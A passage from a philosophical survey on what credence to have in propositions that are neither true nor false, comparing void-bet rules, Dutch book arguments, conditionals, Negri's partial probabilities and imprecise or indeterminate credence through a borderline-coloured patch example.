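Keefe's remark that some people have no degree of belief about a borderline case suggests a further answer, that one should have no credence in a gap. Having no credence differs from having credence 0. An agent with credence 0 in A will sell a bet on A for nothing, whereas an agent with no credence in A has no price at which she would buy or sell it.

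An agent may have no view on some propositions, in which case her credence function B is partial and gives them no number. Most people, for example, have no credence in propositions about the land law of medieval Iceland, although these are plainly true or false. This is easy to confuse with a claim about ideal credences, that someone who knew everything would have no credence in a gap. If that claim is right, the evaluation function V is partial, giving 1 to truths, 0 to falsehoods and no number to gaps.

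Whether V(A) is ever undefined does not settle whether an agent has a credence in A. Suppose V(A) is undefined whenever Patchy is in between. An agent who has only glimpsed Patchy does not know whether it is in between, so she may still want a credence in A. She may also have no credence in A even if V(A) always has a value.

### A status that gives no guidance

Tim Maudlin's theory of the liar paradox gives a reason to leave the ideal attitude undefined. In a review of Maudlin's book *Truth and Paradox*, Lee (2004) explains that, for Maudlin, truth and falsity always come from the state of the world. The world makes some sentences true or false directly, and others get a truth value through their connections to these. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", has no such connection, because evaluating it requires evaluating the claim that it is true, which leads back to the sentence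 itself. Maudlin calls such sentences ungrounded and counts them as neither true nor false.

Maudlin then gives separate rules for what one may assert. One may assert that an ungrounded sentence is not true, but not that it is true or that it is false. So "The liar is not true" is permissible and "The liar is true" is not, although both are ungrounded. Being ungrounded therefore does not determine whether one may assert a sentence. Williams reports that, for Maudlin, the status is a gap and not a third truth value because it gives no guidance for belief or assertion.

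This supports a partial V, because no number can be the ideal credence for every gap. But it does not support withholding belief from every gap, since Maudlin thinks one may assert, and presumably believe, that the liar is not true.

Lee objects that Maudlin has to separate asserting something from asserting that it is true. Ordinarily, someone who asserts a claim takes responsibility for showing that it is true. Maudlin's theory also has trouble with the sentence "It is not permissible to assert this sentence". If the rules permit asserting it, they permit a falsehood, and if they forbid asserting it, they forbid a truth. Maudlin accepts that no set of rules can avoid this. If Lee is right to tie belief to truth, then knowing that a proposition is neither true nor false does give guidance, because one should not believe what is not true. That conclusion is closer to Field's credence of 0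 than to having no credence.

Maudlin's argument is also hard to extend to Patchy. "Patchy is red" is connected to the world through Patchy's colour, and someone who knows the exact shade knows what the sentence depends on. A defender of partial evaluation functions for vague words needs another reason, perhaps that people who know all the facts about a borderline patch can respond differently without any of them making a mistake.

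### Which bets the bookie accepts

What an all-knowing agent would believe about a proposition that is neither true nor false is a separate question from what a bet on it should pay. Williams mentions that a bookie might cancel the bet. Steeger links the two questions with the rule that a bookie accepts no bet on A if V(A) is undefined.

The rule requires a new definition of a Dutch book. Steeger calls a set of propositions testable if at least one evaluation function gives a value to every proposition in it. The agent is open to a Dutch book if some choice of stakes on the members of a finite testable set makes her lose money under every evaluation function that gives every member a value.

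| Patchy's colour | V(A) | V(not-A) |
|---|---|---|
| clear red | 1 | 0 |
| clear orange | 0 | 1 |
| in between | undefined | undefined |

The set containing A and not-A is testable, and only the evaluations (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover it. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these two, so

B(A) + B(not-A) = 1,

whether the agent gives a gap probability 0.01 or 0.99. Field's credences of 0.2 and 0.1 fail the test. The bookie buys a £1 bet on each proposition from her for £0.30 in total, and she pays out £1 if Patchy is clearly red or clearly orange. If Patchy is in between, no money changes hands.

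Some sets are not testable. Suppose a bet that most people will call Patchy orange stands only if Patchy is in between. A bet on A stands only if Patchy is not in between, so no evaluation function covers both. Steeger's definition therefore allows any pair of credences in the two.

### The fair price of a void bet

The requirement that credences in A and not-A sum to 1 does not say how to divide the 1. The agent's probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the three cases do. Suppose she pays q for a £1 bet on A that is void if A is a gap. She gains 1 − q if A is true, loses q if A is false, and neither gains nor loses if A is a gap. The price is fair if her average gain is zero:

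0.2(1 − q) − 0.1q + 0.7 × 0 = 0, so q = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = ⅔.

The same calculation gives ⅓ for not-A. The price of a void bet is thus the probability that A is true, given that A is true or false. In *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022) define probability this way for any sentence that may be neither true nor false, and credit the definition to Cantwell (2006).

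One can also arrive at ⅔ through the weighted average that had a hole in it. Refusing a bet is equivalent to taking the agent's money and returning it if A turns out to be a gap. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, conclude that the numbers for true, false and void are 1, 0 and the price the agent paid. Her own credence therefore fills the hole:

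B(A) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × B(A), so 0.3 × B(A) = 0.2 and B(A) = ⅔.

The gap value then varies between agents, and between propositions for the same agent. If an agent is certain that A is a gap, the equation becomes B(A) = B(A), which every number satisfies, and the ratio becomes 0/0, so the calculation yields no credence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Cantwell's rule to probabilities estimated from language models, and for this reason has to leave out the cases where the probability of having a truth value is practically zero.

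The void rule behaves differently from a fixed gap value as a gap becomes more likely:

| True | False | Gap | B(A) if g = 0 | B(A) if g = ½ | B(A) if bets on gaps are void |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 | ⅔ |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.505 | ⅔ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

On the void rule, the agent's credence in A carries no information about how likely A is to be a gap, so she has to record that separately in her credence in "A is a gap". Someone who is 97 per cent sure that Patchy is borderline still has credence ⅔ that it is red, but she has no credence that it is red once she becomes certain that it is borderline. ⅔ is a sensible price for a bet that Patchy is red, because she will almost certainly get her money back. It is less clear that ⅔ measures how confident she is that Patchy is red.

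Gilio and Sanfilippo describe de Finetti's other test, in which an agent is penalized by her squared error, and prove that it agrees with the betting test for conditional bets, where there is no penalty if the bet is void. If A is true, the credences of Field's agent, 0.2 in A and 0.1 in not-A, have an error of 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, while credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have an error of 0.405. If A is false, the errors are 0.85 and 0.605. The second pair is therefore more accurate whenever A has a truth value. If she weights the errors by her own probabilities, the credences with the lowest expected error are ⅔ and ⅓.

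### Losing only when the bets stand

The bookie who buys bets on A and not-A from Field's agent cannot be sure of a profit, because both bets are void if Patchy is in between. In a classical Dutch book, the agent loses whatever happens.

If a Dutch book had to produce a loss in every case, no set of bets that might all be void could be one. An agent who paid £5 for a £1 bet on A would lose £4 or £5 if the bet stood and get her money back if it were void, so a "credence" of 5 would pass the test. Writers who follow de Finetti therefore ignore the case in which all the bets are void. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) defines an agent as coherent if, leaving that case aside, her possible gains are never all positive or all negative.

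A loss of this kind can still show that something is wrong. Field's agent sells two bets for £0.30 that cost her £0.70 with probability 0.3 and never bring her a profit. By her own probabilities the deal is worth −£0.21, so she has a good reason to refuse it. If she is certain that A is a gap, however, she no longer has that reason, because she has ruled out the cases in which she would lose and so expects to lose nothing. A classical Dutch book still gives an agent a reason to refuse, because she loses in every case she thinks possible.

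One can reply that someone certain that A is a gap should still have sensible credences on the supposition that it is not. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) adopts a rule of this kind, on which the conditional probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1 even if the condition has probability 0. That seems right for conditional credences, since someone who is sure that Patchy is borderline can still ask what she would think if it were not. But her answer is conditional on that supposition, so it does not follow that she must have any credence in A itself.

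The betting argument is stronger if the agent is uncertain and also has credences about A's status. Suppose that her credence is 0.2 in "determinately A", 0.7 in "A is a gap" and 0.55 in A, with bets on A void if A is a gap. The bookie buys a £1 bet on A from her and sells her two other bets:

| | £1 bet on A, which she sells for £0.55 | £1 bet on "determinately A", which she buys for £0.20 | £0.60 bet on "A is a gap", which she buys for £0.42 | Total |
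|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −£0.45 | +£0.80 | −£0.42 | −£0.07 |
| A is false | +£0.55 | −£0.20 | −£0.42 | −£0.07 |
| A is a gap | void | −£0.20 | +£0.18 | −£0.02 |

She loses in every case, including the one in which the bet on A is void. Similar bets guarantee a loss for an agent with any credence in A other than ⅔. So the void rule fixes a unique credence for an agent with these probabilities, just as a fixed gap value does.

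This argument uses Gilio and Sanfilippo's convention, which ignores a case only if *all* the bets are void in it. Steeger's definition ignores a case if *any* of the propositions lacks a value. Suppose the agent has credence ⅔ in A and pays £0.70 for a £1 bet on "A is a gap" and about 7p for a 10p bet on A. If Patchy is clearly red or clearly orange, she loses more than £0.66. If Patchy is in between, she wins £0.30, but Steeger's definition ignores that case because V(A) is undefined. The definition therefore makes her open to a "Dutch book" for thinking that A might be a gap. Gilio and Sanfilippo's convention is better for Patchy, though the difficulty does not affect the quantum propositions for which Steeger devised the definition, because none of them states that another lacks a value.

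### Conditionals as void bets

The void rule works best for conditionals. Suppose someone bets that if it rains, the match will be cancelled. She wins if it rains and the organisers cancel the match, and loses if it rains and the match takes place. If it stays dry, it is natural to call the bet off. Bruno de Finetti proposed in the 1930s that a conditional works in the same way. According to *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (2019), he regarded the assertion of a conditional as an assertion that the speaker retracts if the condition fails. The conditional is then neither true nor false. W. V. Quine wrote similarly that, when the condition is false, the assertion is "as if it had never been made".

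Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 that it rains and the organisers cancel the match, 0.1 that it rains and the match takes place, and 0.7 that it stays dry. The natural credence that the match will be cancelled if it rains is ⅔, since cancellation is twice as likely as play in that case. The void rule gives this answer, whereas gap values of 0, ½ and 1 give 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9. The last figure is also the credence if the conditional means "it will stay dry, or the match will be cancelled". Égré and colleagues point out that this reading makes a conditional almost certain whenever its condition is unlikely, whether or not its two parts are connected. A gap value of 0 is no better, since it makes such a conditional almost certainly wrong.

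Adams's Thesis, named after Ernest Adams, is the principle that the probability of "if A then C" is the conditional probability of C given A. Égré and colleagues report that experiments support it well when the condition is relevant to the rest of the sentence, though the full evidence is more complicated.

David Lewis showed in 1976 that Adams's Thesis conflicts with treating a conditional as an ordinary proposition. Let R be "it rains" and C "the organisers cancel the match". If the usual rules apply, one can split the probability of "if R then C" into the cases C and not-C:

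P(if R then C) = P(if R then C, given C) × P(C) + P(if R then C, given not-C) × P(not-C).

Given C, the match is off whether or not it rains, so by Adams's Thesis the conditional has probability 1, and given not-C it has probability 0. The right-hand side therefore equals P(C), and the condition makes no difference. If the organisers would cancel only because of rain, P(C) is 0.2, although the conditional should have probability ⅔.

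The void rule avoids this result because it does not allow the first step. C and not-C have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, but most of the 0.8 consists of dry days, when the bet is void. Among the days when the bet stands, C and not-C have probabilities 0.2/0.3 and 0.1/0.3, and with these weights the sum is ⅔. So an agent who follows the void rule cannot split a credence into cases in the ordinary way when a bet is more likely to be void in one case than in another.

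Adams and Dorothy Edgington go further. They hold that conditionals do not express propositions, or have truth conditions only in part, and that conditional probability measures how far one should accept them. If so, conditionals are not examples of propositions that are neither true nor false. Égré and colleagues prefer to treat conditionals as propositions that can have a third status besides true and false. They argue that people do call a conditional true when its antecedent and consequent both turn out to be true, and that Adams admitted this. An account without truth conditions also has trouble with conditionals inside longer sentences.

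Compound sentences are also difficult for the void rule. Suppose a fair coin has landed, independently of Patchy's colour, and consider "Patchy is red and the coin landed heads". On the strong Kleene tables, this is true with probability 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. It is false with probability ½ + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, because tails is enough to make it false, and neither true nor false with the remaining probability of 0.35. The void rule therefore gives it a credence of 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15. But the credences in its two parts are ⅔ and ½, so one would expect ⅓ if they are independent, and classical probability requires at least ⅔ + ½ − 1 = ⅙ in any case.

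Égré and colleagues use a different table, on which a gap makes no difference to a conjunction, so a truth joined to a gap is true. They adopt it because of sentences that join two conditionals, such as "If it is sunny, John will go to the beach, and if it is wet, he will go to the museum." This should count as true if it is sunny and John goes to the beach. On the strong Kleene tables it can never be true, because one half is always a gap. On Égré and colleagues' table, however, a conjunction can be more probable than one of its parts. "Patchy is red and 7 is prime" is true with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and false with probability 0.1, so its credence is 0.9, while the credence of "Patchy is red" is only ⅔.

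Gilio and Sanfilippo check four three-valued logics and find that none preserves all the basic properties of probability. They instead allow a conjunction to take values between 0 and 1, using the agent's credence for any part that is void. "Patchy is red and the coin landed heads" then has the value ⅔ if the coin landed heads and Patchy is in between. Its credence is 0.1 × 1 + 0.35 × ⅔ = ⅓, as expected. *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* (2026) applies the same method to conditionals that contain other conditionals, again avoiding Lewis's result. The drawback is that a compound's value in a given case depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the facts of that case.

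None of this shows that the void rule is right for Patchy. A speaker who says what will happen if it rains intends to commit herself only if it does, so the rule follows from her intention. But a speaker who says that Patchy is red doesn't limit her commitment in this way. If she learns that Patchy is borderline, she may say that she was wrong or half right, and she need not think that she said nothing.

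### Negri's theorem for partial events

In *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, Negri (2018) takes another approach, in which an agent does not get her money back if she bets on a proposition that turns out to be neither true nor false. A partial event is one that may happen, fail to happen, or do neither. Suppose an event happens when a die lands on 2 or 4, fails to happen on 5, and does neither on 1, 3 or 6. Negri gives it a pair of probabilities, ⅓ for happening and ⅙ for failing to happen. Similarly, "Patchy is red" gets the pair (0.2, 0.1). The two numbers never sum to more than 1, and compound sentences follow the strong Kleene tables.

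Bets also have two parts. In effect, the agent buys a bet on the truth of A for 0.2 and sells a bet on its falsity for 0.1. The parts pay in different goods, and Negri suggests money for one and physical pain for the other. If both stakes are 1, the results are:

| | Money | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| A is a gap | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| A is false | −0.2 | +0.9 |

Less pain is a benefit, so she is best off if A is true. A set of bets is a Dutch book if the number for pain is larger than the number for money in every case. It is a *weak* Dutch book if the number for pain is never smaller and is larger in at least one case. Negri proves that an agent who is not open to a weak Dutch book obeys four rules:

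- logical truths get the pair (1, 0);
- the pairs satisfy inclusion–exclusion;
- the pair for not-A is the pair for A in reverse order;
- a sentence that can never be false gets 0 as its second number.

Despite the word "partial", this theory assigns every sentence a pair of numbers, even a sentence that is certain to be a gap, which gets (0, 0). So it is not a theory of having no credence. The two numbers are the credences that someone who uses strong Kleene logic with a gap value of 0 has in the sentence and in its negation. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives the void price, which is ⅔ for both Patchy and the event with the die. So Negri's agent and the agent who makes void bets may agree about all the probabilities and differ only over what happens to the stake.

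Negri's argument assumes that money and pain cannot in principle be balanced and reduced to a single number, but the definition of a Dutch book compares their sizes. If an agent cannot compare them, it is unclear why more pain than money should count as a loss. Requiring agents to avoid weak Dutch books is also too demanding. Suppose an agent is certain that Patchy is in between and so has the pair (0, 0). With stakes of −1 for money and 1 for pain, she loses money if A is true, suffers pain if A is false, and breaks even if A is a gap. This is a weak Dutch book, although she obeys all four rules and is sure she will break even. Anyone who is certain of something that might have been otherwise faces the same problem. Negri proves only that agents without weak Dutch books obey the rules, and this example shows that the converse is false.

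Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, also let credences in A and not-A sum to less than 1, and cite a Dutch book argument by Childers, Majer and Milne for such credences. They divide an agent's attitude into four parts: belief, disbelief, uncertainty and conflict, the last for evidence that supports both A and not-A. For Patchy these would be 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. But they treat a gap as a lack of information about a proposition that may well be true or false. An agent who thinks Patchy is probably borderline and another who has seen too little of it to judge could therefore have the same numbers, though only the first has any doubt about bivalence.

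### When to withhold

An agent with no credences announces no betting prices, so a bookie cannot exploit her and she is trivially coherent. An agent with credence 0.3 in A and 0.3 in not-A can escape the Dutch book against her by giving up either credence. Coherence never counts against withholding credence, so it cannot show that withholding is right for truth-value gaps but wrong for other propositions.

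Coherence does limit which credences an agent can add to the ones she has. De Finetti proved that an agent with coherent credences can always add credences in further propositions and remain coherent. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that A is true, 0.1 that it is false and 0.7 that it is neither. She may decline to form a credence in A, but the void rule allows only ⅔ if she forms one. If she is certain that A is neither true nor false, the rule allows every number from 0 to 1, and having no credence in A seems the most natural response.

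Steeger objects that withholding restricts what people can express, because they cannot have any degree of confidence in many statements they seem to understand. The objection is stronger if gaps are meaningless propositions. A change in the weather may affect whether "It is raining" is true, but it surely cannot make the sentence unintelligible. Likewise, "Patchy is red" does not lose its meaning when someone repaints Patchy in a borderline shade. One can avoid that consequence by treating gaps as meaningful propositions with a third status, but if they still have no ideal credence, the restriction on belief remains.

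The restriction matters most for the open future. A passenger who thinks the future is open would have no credence in catching her train and none in missing it, so she could not weigh the two when deciding whether to leave early. A bookie could avoid voiding her bet by settling it in the evening, when the proposition has a truth value. But then its present lack of a truth value would not affect the price of the bet, and she might as well have an ordinary credence.

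The remaining difficulty is that agents often do not know which propositions are gaps, and without that knowledge they cannot follow the advice to have no credence in gaps. The agent who glimpsed Patchy thinks that the ideal credence in A may be 1, may be 0, and may not exist, and she cannot average these possibilities because the third has no number. Under the void rule, she leaves out the third possibility and averages the other two, so she withholds credence only if she is certain that A is a gap. She could instead withhold credence whenever a gap is possible, but almost any word might be vague in some case, so she would have very few credences left.

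A compromise is for her to withhold credence if the probability of a gap is above some threshold, such as ½. She would have no credence in "Patchy is red", which is a gap with probability 0.7. But "Patchy is red and the coin landed heads" is a gap with probability only 0.35 on the strong Kleene tables, so she would have a credence in the conjunction but none in its first conjunct. Any threshold below 1 has consequences of this kind, and coherence gives no reason to choose one threshold over another.

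## Unsettled credence

Someone who doubts that any one number describes her confidence that Patchy is red need not conclude that she has no confidence, because her credence may be unsettled.

### Sets of credence functions

Philosophers usually represent such a state by a set of credence functions, each of which obeys the rules of probability, and call this imprecise credence. The rules do not determine how the agent with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for Patchy should divide the 0.7 between "Patchy is red" and "Patchy is not red", so she can admit every division. Her set then has a function for each credence in "Patchy is red" from 0.2 to 0.9, and each function gives the remainder to "Patchy is not red".

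The lowest credences in the set, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for not-A, are also those of Field's rejectionist. But in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives two reasons to think that the set and his Dempster–Shafer function describe different states.

The lower bounds of a set of credence functions can violate the Dempster–Shafer inequality for disjunctions. Let H be "this fair coin lands heads", and let C be an unrelated proposition whose credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across the agent's functions. Let E be "H if and only if C". Every function gives ½ to H and ½ to E. "H and E" is true when H and C are both true, so its lowest credence is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. "H or E" is false only when the coin lands tails and C is true, so its lowest credence is 1 − ½ × 0.8 = 0.6. The inequality requires this to be at least ½ + ½ − 0.1 = 0.9.

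The other reason is that lower bounds lose information. If the agent thinks that two propositions are independent but has no idea how likely either is, every combination of them that is not a logical truth has a lower bound of 0. The bounds would be the same if she had no view about their independence. Field's set in this example is not convex, because an average of two of its functions may make the propositions dependent, although his general definition requires convexity. But lower bounds lose information even when the set is convex. Suppose a ball is red, blue or green, and the agent thinks only that red is at least as likely as blue. The only nontrivial lower bound is ½, for "red or green", and this is compatible with blue being more likely than red.

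A set of credence functions can be read in two ways. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, prefers to treat the whole set as the agent's determinate attitude. On this reading, the agent is more confident in one proposition than in another if every function gives the first at least as much credence and some function gives it more. If the functions disagree, the agent is undecided. On the supervaluationist reading, each function is an acceptable way of making the agent's state precise, and it is indeterminate which function gives the agent's credences. Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, argues that the supervaluationist has a simpler account of sentences that compare two people's beliefs, and can allow for higher-order vagueness in a way that the defender of imprecise credence cannot.

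### "I do not believe this"

Michael Caie offers an argument that some attitudes must be indeterminate. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, considers the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true" and three requirements on a rational agent:

- Consistency: she does not believe both a proposition and its negation.
- Evidence: if her evidence makes a proposition certain, she believes it.
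- Possibility: if she has made no earlier mistake, she can meet all the requirements of rationality.

Suppose that the agent always knows whether she believes the sentence, and knows that it is true exactly when she does not believe it. If she does not believe it, she knows this, so her evidence makes it certain that the sentence is true, and Evidence requires her to believe it. If she does believe it, she knows this, so her evidence makes it certain that the sentence is not true. Evidence then requires her to believe that it is not true, and Consistency requires her to stop believing that it is true. By excluded middle, she either believes the sentence or does not, so she breaks a requirement either way, which Possibility rules out.

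One reply, which Caie traces to Earl Conee, is that evidence does not require a belief if forming the belief would destroy the evidence. The agent could then refrain from believing the sentence without fault. Caie answers with a version that does not use Evidence. The agent considers the proposition that she does not believe *this very proposition*. If she does not believe it, she believes that she does not, because she knows her own mind. But to believe that is to believe the proposition itself. She therefore has to believe it, and since she knows that she does, she also believes its negation.

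This version requires the sentence to express a proposition, which someone with Rumfitt's view of the liar would deny. Caie defends the requirement by arguing that a self-referring sentence can appear in a true belief report. Suppose the only sentence on a blackboard is "The proposition expressed by the sentence on the blackboard is not true", but John thinks it is "2 + 2 = 5". It seems true that John believes that the proposition expressed by the sentence on the blackboard is not true, so the words after "believes that" express something he can believe.

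The argument also works for credences. Consider "My credence in this sentence is not above 0.9", and suppose the agent is certain what her credence in it is. If it is above 0.9, she is certain the sentence is false, so her credence should be 0. If it is 0.9 or less, she is certain the sentence is true, so her credence should be 1. The argument assumes that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to at most 1, not exactly 1, so it also applies to Field's agent.

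Caie proposes that it can be indeterminate whether the agent believes the sentence. Someone who gives up excluded middle for the liar can also give it up for "she believes the sentence", and the argument can then no longer assume that she either believes it or doesn't. A supervaluationist keeps excluded middle but denies that reasoning by cases is always valid. Caie constructs models of both kinds in which the agent knows what she does and doesn't believe, has consistent beliefs and believes everything that follows from them. Caie concludes that anyone who revises classical logic because of the liar should accept that belief can be indeterminate, but does not claim that the liar compels anyone to revise it.

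### From the paradox to other gaps

Caie then argues against Field's view that one should reject whatever one takes to be indeterminate. If it is indeterminate whether the agent believes the sentence, it is indeterminate whether the sentence is true, and she can know this. On Field's view, she should then not believe it. But if she does not believe it, her evidence makes it certain, so she ought to believe it. This reasoning does not use excluded middle or argue by cases, so the earlier solution cannot block it. It also rules out agnosticism and withholding belief, because both involve not believing the sentence. Requiring her to believe it would fail as well. Caie concludes that whenever one ought to regard a proposition as indeterminate, it ought to be indeterminate whether one believes it.

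Field argues instead that one should reject both the liar sentence and its negation. Each entails a contradiction, one should reject contradictions, and one should be at least as confident in a conclusion as in the premise that entails it. Caie replies that one should never *determinately fail to reject* a contradiction, and that people easily confuse this with the stronger rule that one should always reject it. The weaker rule allows it to be indeterminate whether one rejects "the liar sentence is true and not true".

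Conclusions about these sentences do not easily carry over to Patchy. Patchy's colour does not depend on what anyone believes, so an agent who is certain that Patchy is a gap can have credence 0 in A without breaking Consistency or Evidence. Caie thinks it ad hoc to have one rule for paradoxical beliefs and another for ordinary gaps. But a rejectionist can reply that the difference is relevant, since rejecting the paradoxical sentence changes the evidence about whether it is true, whereas rejecting "Patchy is red" does not.

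### A stable set without a stable number

Similar situations can arise outside logic. Bowen takes an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If Alice has credence x that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces. But no credence is stable for the sentence α, "My credence in α is below 0.5". If the credence is below 0.5, α is true and the credence should be 1. Otherwise α is false and the credence should be 0.

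Campbell-Moore's *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) looks for stable states in such cases by adapting a method from the theory of truth. Saul Kripke introduced this method with the strong Kleene tables and also suggested combining it with supervaluation, as *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) describes. In the supervaluational version, one starts with no sentences in the extension of "true" and considers all the acceptable ways of extending it. One then adds the sentences that hold on all of them, which leaves fewer acceptable ways, and repeats this until nothing changes. The liar is still unsettled at the resulting fixed point. The method works only if at least one acceptable way remains at every stage.

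Campbell-Moore applies this kind of account to rational credences, to find indeterminate states that do not undermine themselves. For the sentence α, one such state is the set containing the credences 0 and 1. If the agent's credence in α is 0, α is true and she should have credence 1. If her credence is 1, α is false and she should have credence 0. The credences she should have are therefore again 0 and 1, so the set is stable even though neither credence is stable on its own.

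Bowen's answer to α is to suspend judgment, which she represents by a set of credences that describes a determinate attitude. On the supervaluationist reading, α is true on one way of making the agent's state precise and false on another. This avoids the worry that an agent whose determinate attitude is a set has no credence below 0.5, so that α is false and the agent should have credence 0 in it. Bowen uses the same reading at the next level. If a new paradoxical sentence is about the contents of the agent's set, she says it should be indeterminate which set the agent has. A further sentence about this indeterminacy requires a further level, and so on without end. According to the University of Bristol, Campbell-Moore's latest work on such cases is the chapter *Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations*, from April 2026.

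### Williams against indeterminate belief

The case for indeterminate belief about Patchy needs a basis other than self-reference. One is the norm that we should believe what is true. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, examines a view on which every proposition is true or false, but it is indeterminate which acceptable line for "red" is correct. Suppose the in-between case is a single shade. The agent's credence in A should be 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the correct line counts this shade as red, and 0.2 if it does not. It is indeterminate which of these credences she ought to have, but 0.55 is determinately wrong, because it is not the right credence on any acceptable line.

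An epistemicist who was equally unsure on which side of the line the shade falls would have credence 0.55, so the two views give different advice. Suppose the agent can choose one of three prizes:

| Prize | Value if B(A) = 0.2 | Value if B(A) = 0.9 | Value if B(A) = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 if Patchy is red | £0.20 | £0.90 | £0.55 |
| £1 if Patchy is not red | £0.80 | £0.10 | £0.45 |
| £0.60 for certain | £0.60 | £0.60 | £0.60 |

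An epistemicist should take the certain £0.60. On the view that Williams examines, this is determinately a mistake, because on every line some other prize is better. Someone whose set contains every credence from 0.2 to 0.9 may take the £0.60, since it is the best choice on some of those credences. Isaac Levi's theory of choice with sets of probabilities requires the set to be convex, so it always includes the credences between any two of its members.

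The ban on compromise makes this a poor account of the open future, as Williams concludes. Suppose ten miners will enter one of two shafts in half an hour and a flood is on its way. Blocking a shaft saves everyone if they enter that one and drowns everyone if they enter the other. Doing nothing leads to one death either way and is clearly the responsible choice. But if it is now indeterminate which shaft they will enter, then on each possible future, blocking the shaft they enter is better than doing nothing. The view therefore implies that doing nothing is determinately wrong.

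If the credence that an agent ought to have is indeterminate, one might expect her to aim for an indeterminate belief. David Barnett defends this view, arguing that we should aim to clearly satisfy the rule "if it seems that A, believe A". When Patchy is borderline, it is unclear whether it seems red, so it should be unclear whether we believe that it is. Williams raises several difficulties. It is hard to say what behaviour would show that someone has an indeterminate belief. The agent would also have to believe that Patchy is red on exactly the lines on which it is red, and nothing in her head could make her belief match the patch's colour in this way. Finally, if she wants red things and someone offers her Patchy, it is indeterminate whether her beliefs and desires lead her to take it. But she must either take it or refuse it, and whichever she does, she cannot say that she acted rightly.

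The difficulty about matching does not arise in Caie's original case. There the sentence is about the agent's own belief, so its truth and her belief are linked automatically. For Patchy, something else would have to link the two.

Williams recommends keeping ordinary norms, such as "believe what is true", and dropping the aim of satisfying them determinately. The agent then forms a view. If she has credence 0.9 and her friend has 0.2, one of them is right, but a neutral judge with opinions only about determinate matters could not say which. Williams calls both credences weakly permissible, meaning that neither is open to criticism from a neutral standpoint. Where a decision depends on a truth-value gap, she may judge and act either way, without grounds for her choice.

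### No rule for gaps

*Indeterminacy and normative silence* (Williams 2012) gives a more general reason not to expect one right attitude. People react very differently to propositions that philosophers call indeterminate, and theorists disagree about the proper reaction even to borderline cases of vague words. Williams builds on Maudlin's idea that a proposition's status may give no guidance for belief. He proposes that if p is indeterminate, the general norms of truth place "no constraints on what the Godlike attitude to p should be".

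Neither observation proves this. People may react differently to a spinning coin and a borderline patch because the two are different phenomena with the same label. Theorists may disagree about Patchy only because some of them are mistaken.

Coherence still limits an agent's credences even if we don't specify the ideal attitude to a gap. Suppose that an all-knowing agent could have any credence in A, and any in not-A, when Patchy is a gap. The agent with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 is then coherent if her credence in A is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 and her credence in not-A is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. All the earlier answers that give her a number fall within these limits.

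Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, accepts that no single attitude is correct but thinks that Williams allows too many. Under what she calls modest pluralism, an agent may choose only among attitudes that the rules of probability already allow for other propositions. A set of credence functions represents a determinate attitude, while a set of such sets represents an indeterminate one, and each set in it is an acceptable way of making the agent's attitude determinate. Bowen also permits a single precise credence function.

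For Patchy, the agent may therefore have credence 0.55, or the set of all credences from 0.2 to 0.9. She may also be in an indeterminate state between, say, the set from 0.2 to 0.4 and the set from 0.6 to 0.9. But she may not have credences of 0.2 in A and 0.1 in not-A, because no probability function gives those numbers. A rejectionist will object that this assumes the point at issue, since these credences are coherent if the gap value is 0, and the probability axioms bind her only if one already rejects that value. Bowen imposes the axioms on the grounds that logical norms constrain rational attitudes in general and that the underlying logic is broadly classical. But Field's earlier view combined classical logic with credences that break the axioms.

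### Betting against a set

The betting test assumed that the agent has one price at which she would both buy and sell. If she has a set of credence functions, the test also needs a rule for which bets she accepts. On a cautious rule, she accepts a bet only if it has no expected loss under any function in her set. If the set contains all credences in A from 0.2 to 0.9, she buys a £1 bet on A for £0.20 or less and sells one for £0.90 or more. At any price in between, she may do neither.

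A Dutch book against her is then a collection of bets that she accepts and that together lose her money in every case. If some function in her set is coherent, the averaging argument for single credence functions still applies, since each bet she accepts has an average gain of zero or more under that function. One coherent member is therefore enough to make her safe, even if all the others are incoherent. A coherent average of members is also enough, even if no member is coherent, because a bet with an average gain of zero or more under every member also has one under any average of them.

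Whether her set has a coherent member depends on the gap value g. With g = ½, the pair 0.55 and 0.45 is coherent and belongs to her set, so she is safe from a sure loss. With g = 0, the only coherent pair is 0.2 and 0.1, which is not in her set. All her functions value the bets on A and not-A at £1 together, and a £1 bet on "A is determinate" at £0.30. The bookie sells her the pair for £1 and buys the determinacy bet from her for £0.30. The payouts cancel in every case, so she loses £0.70.

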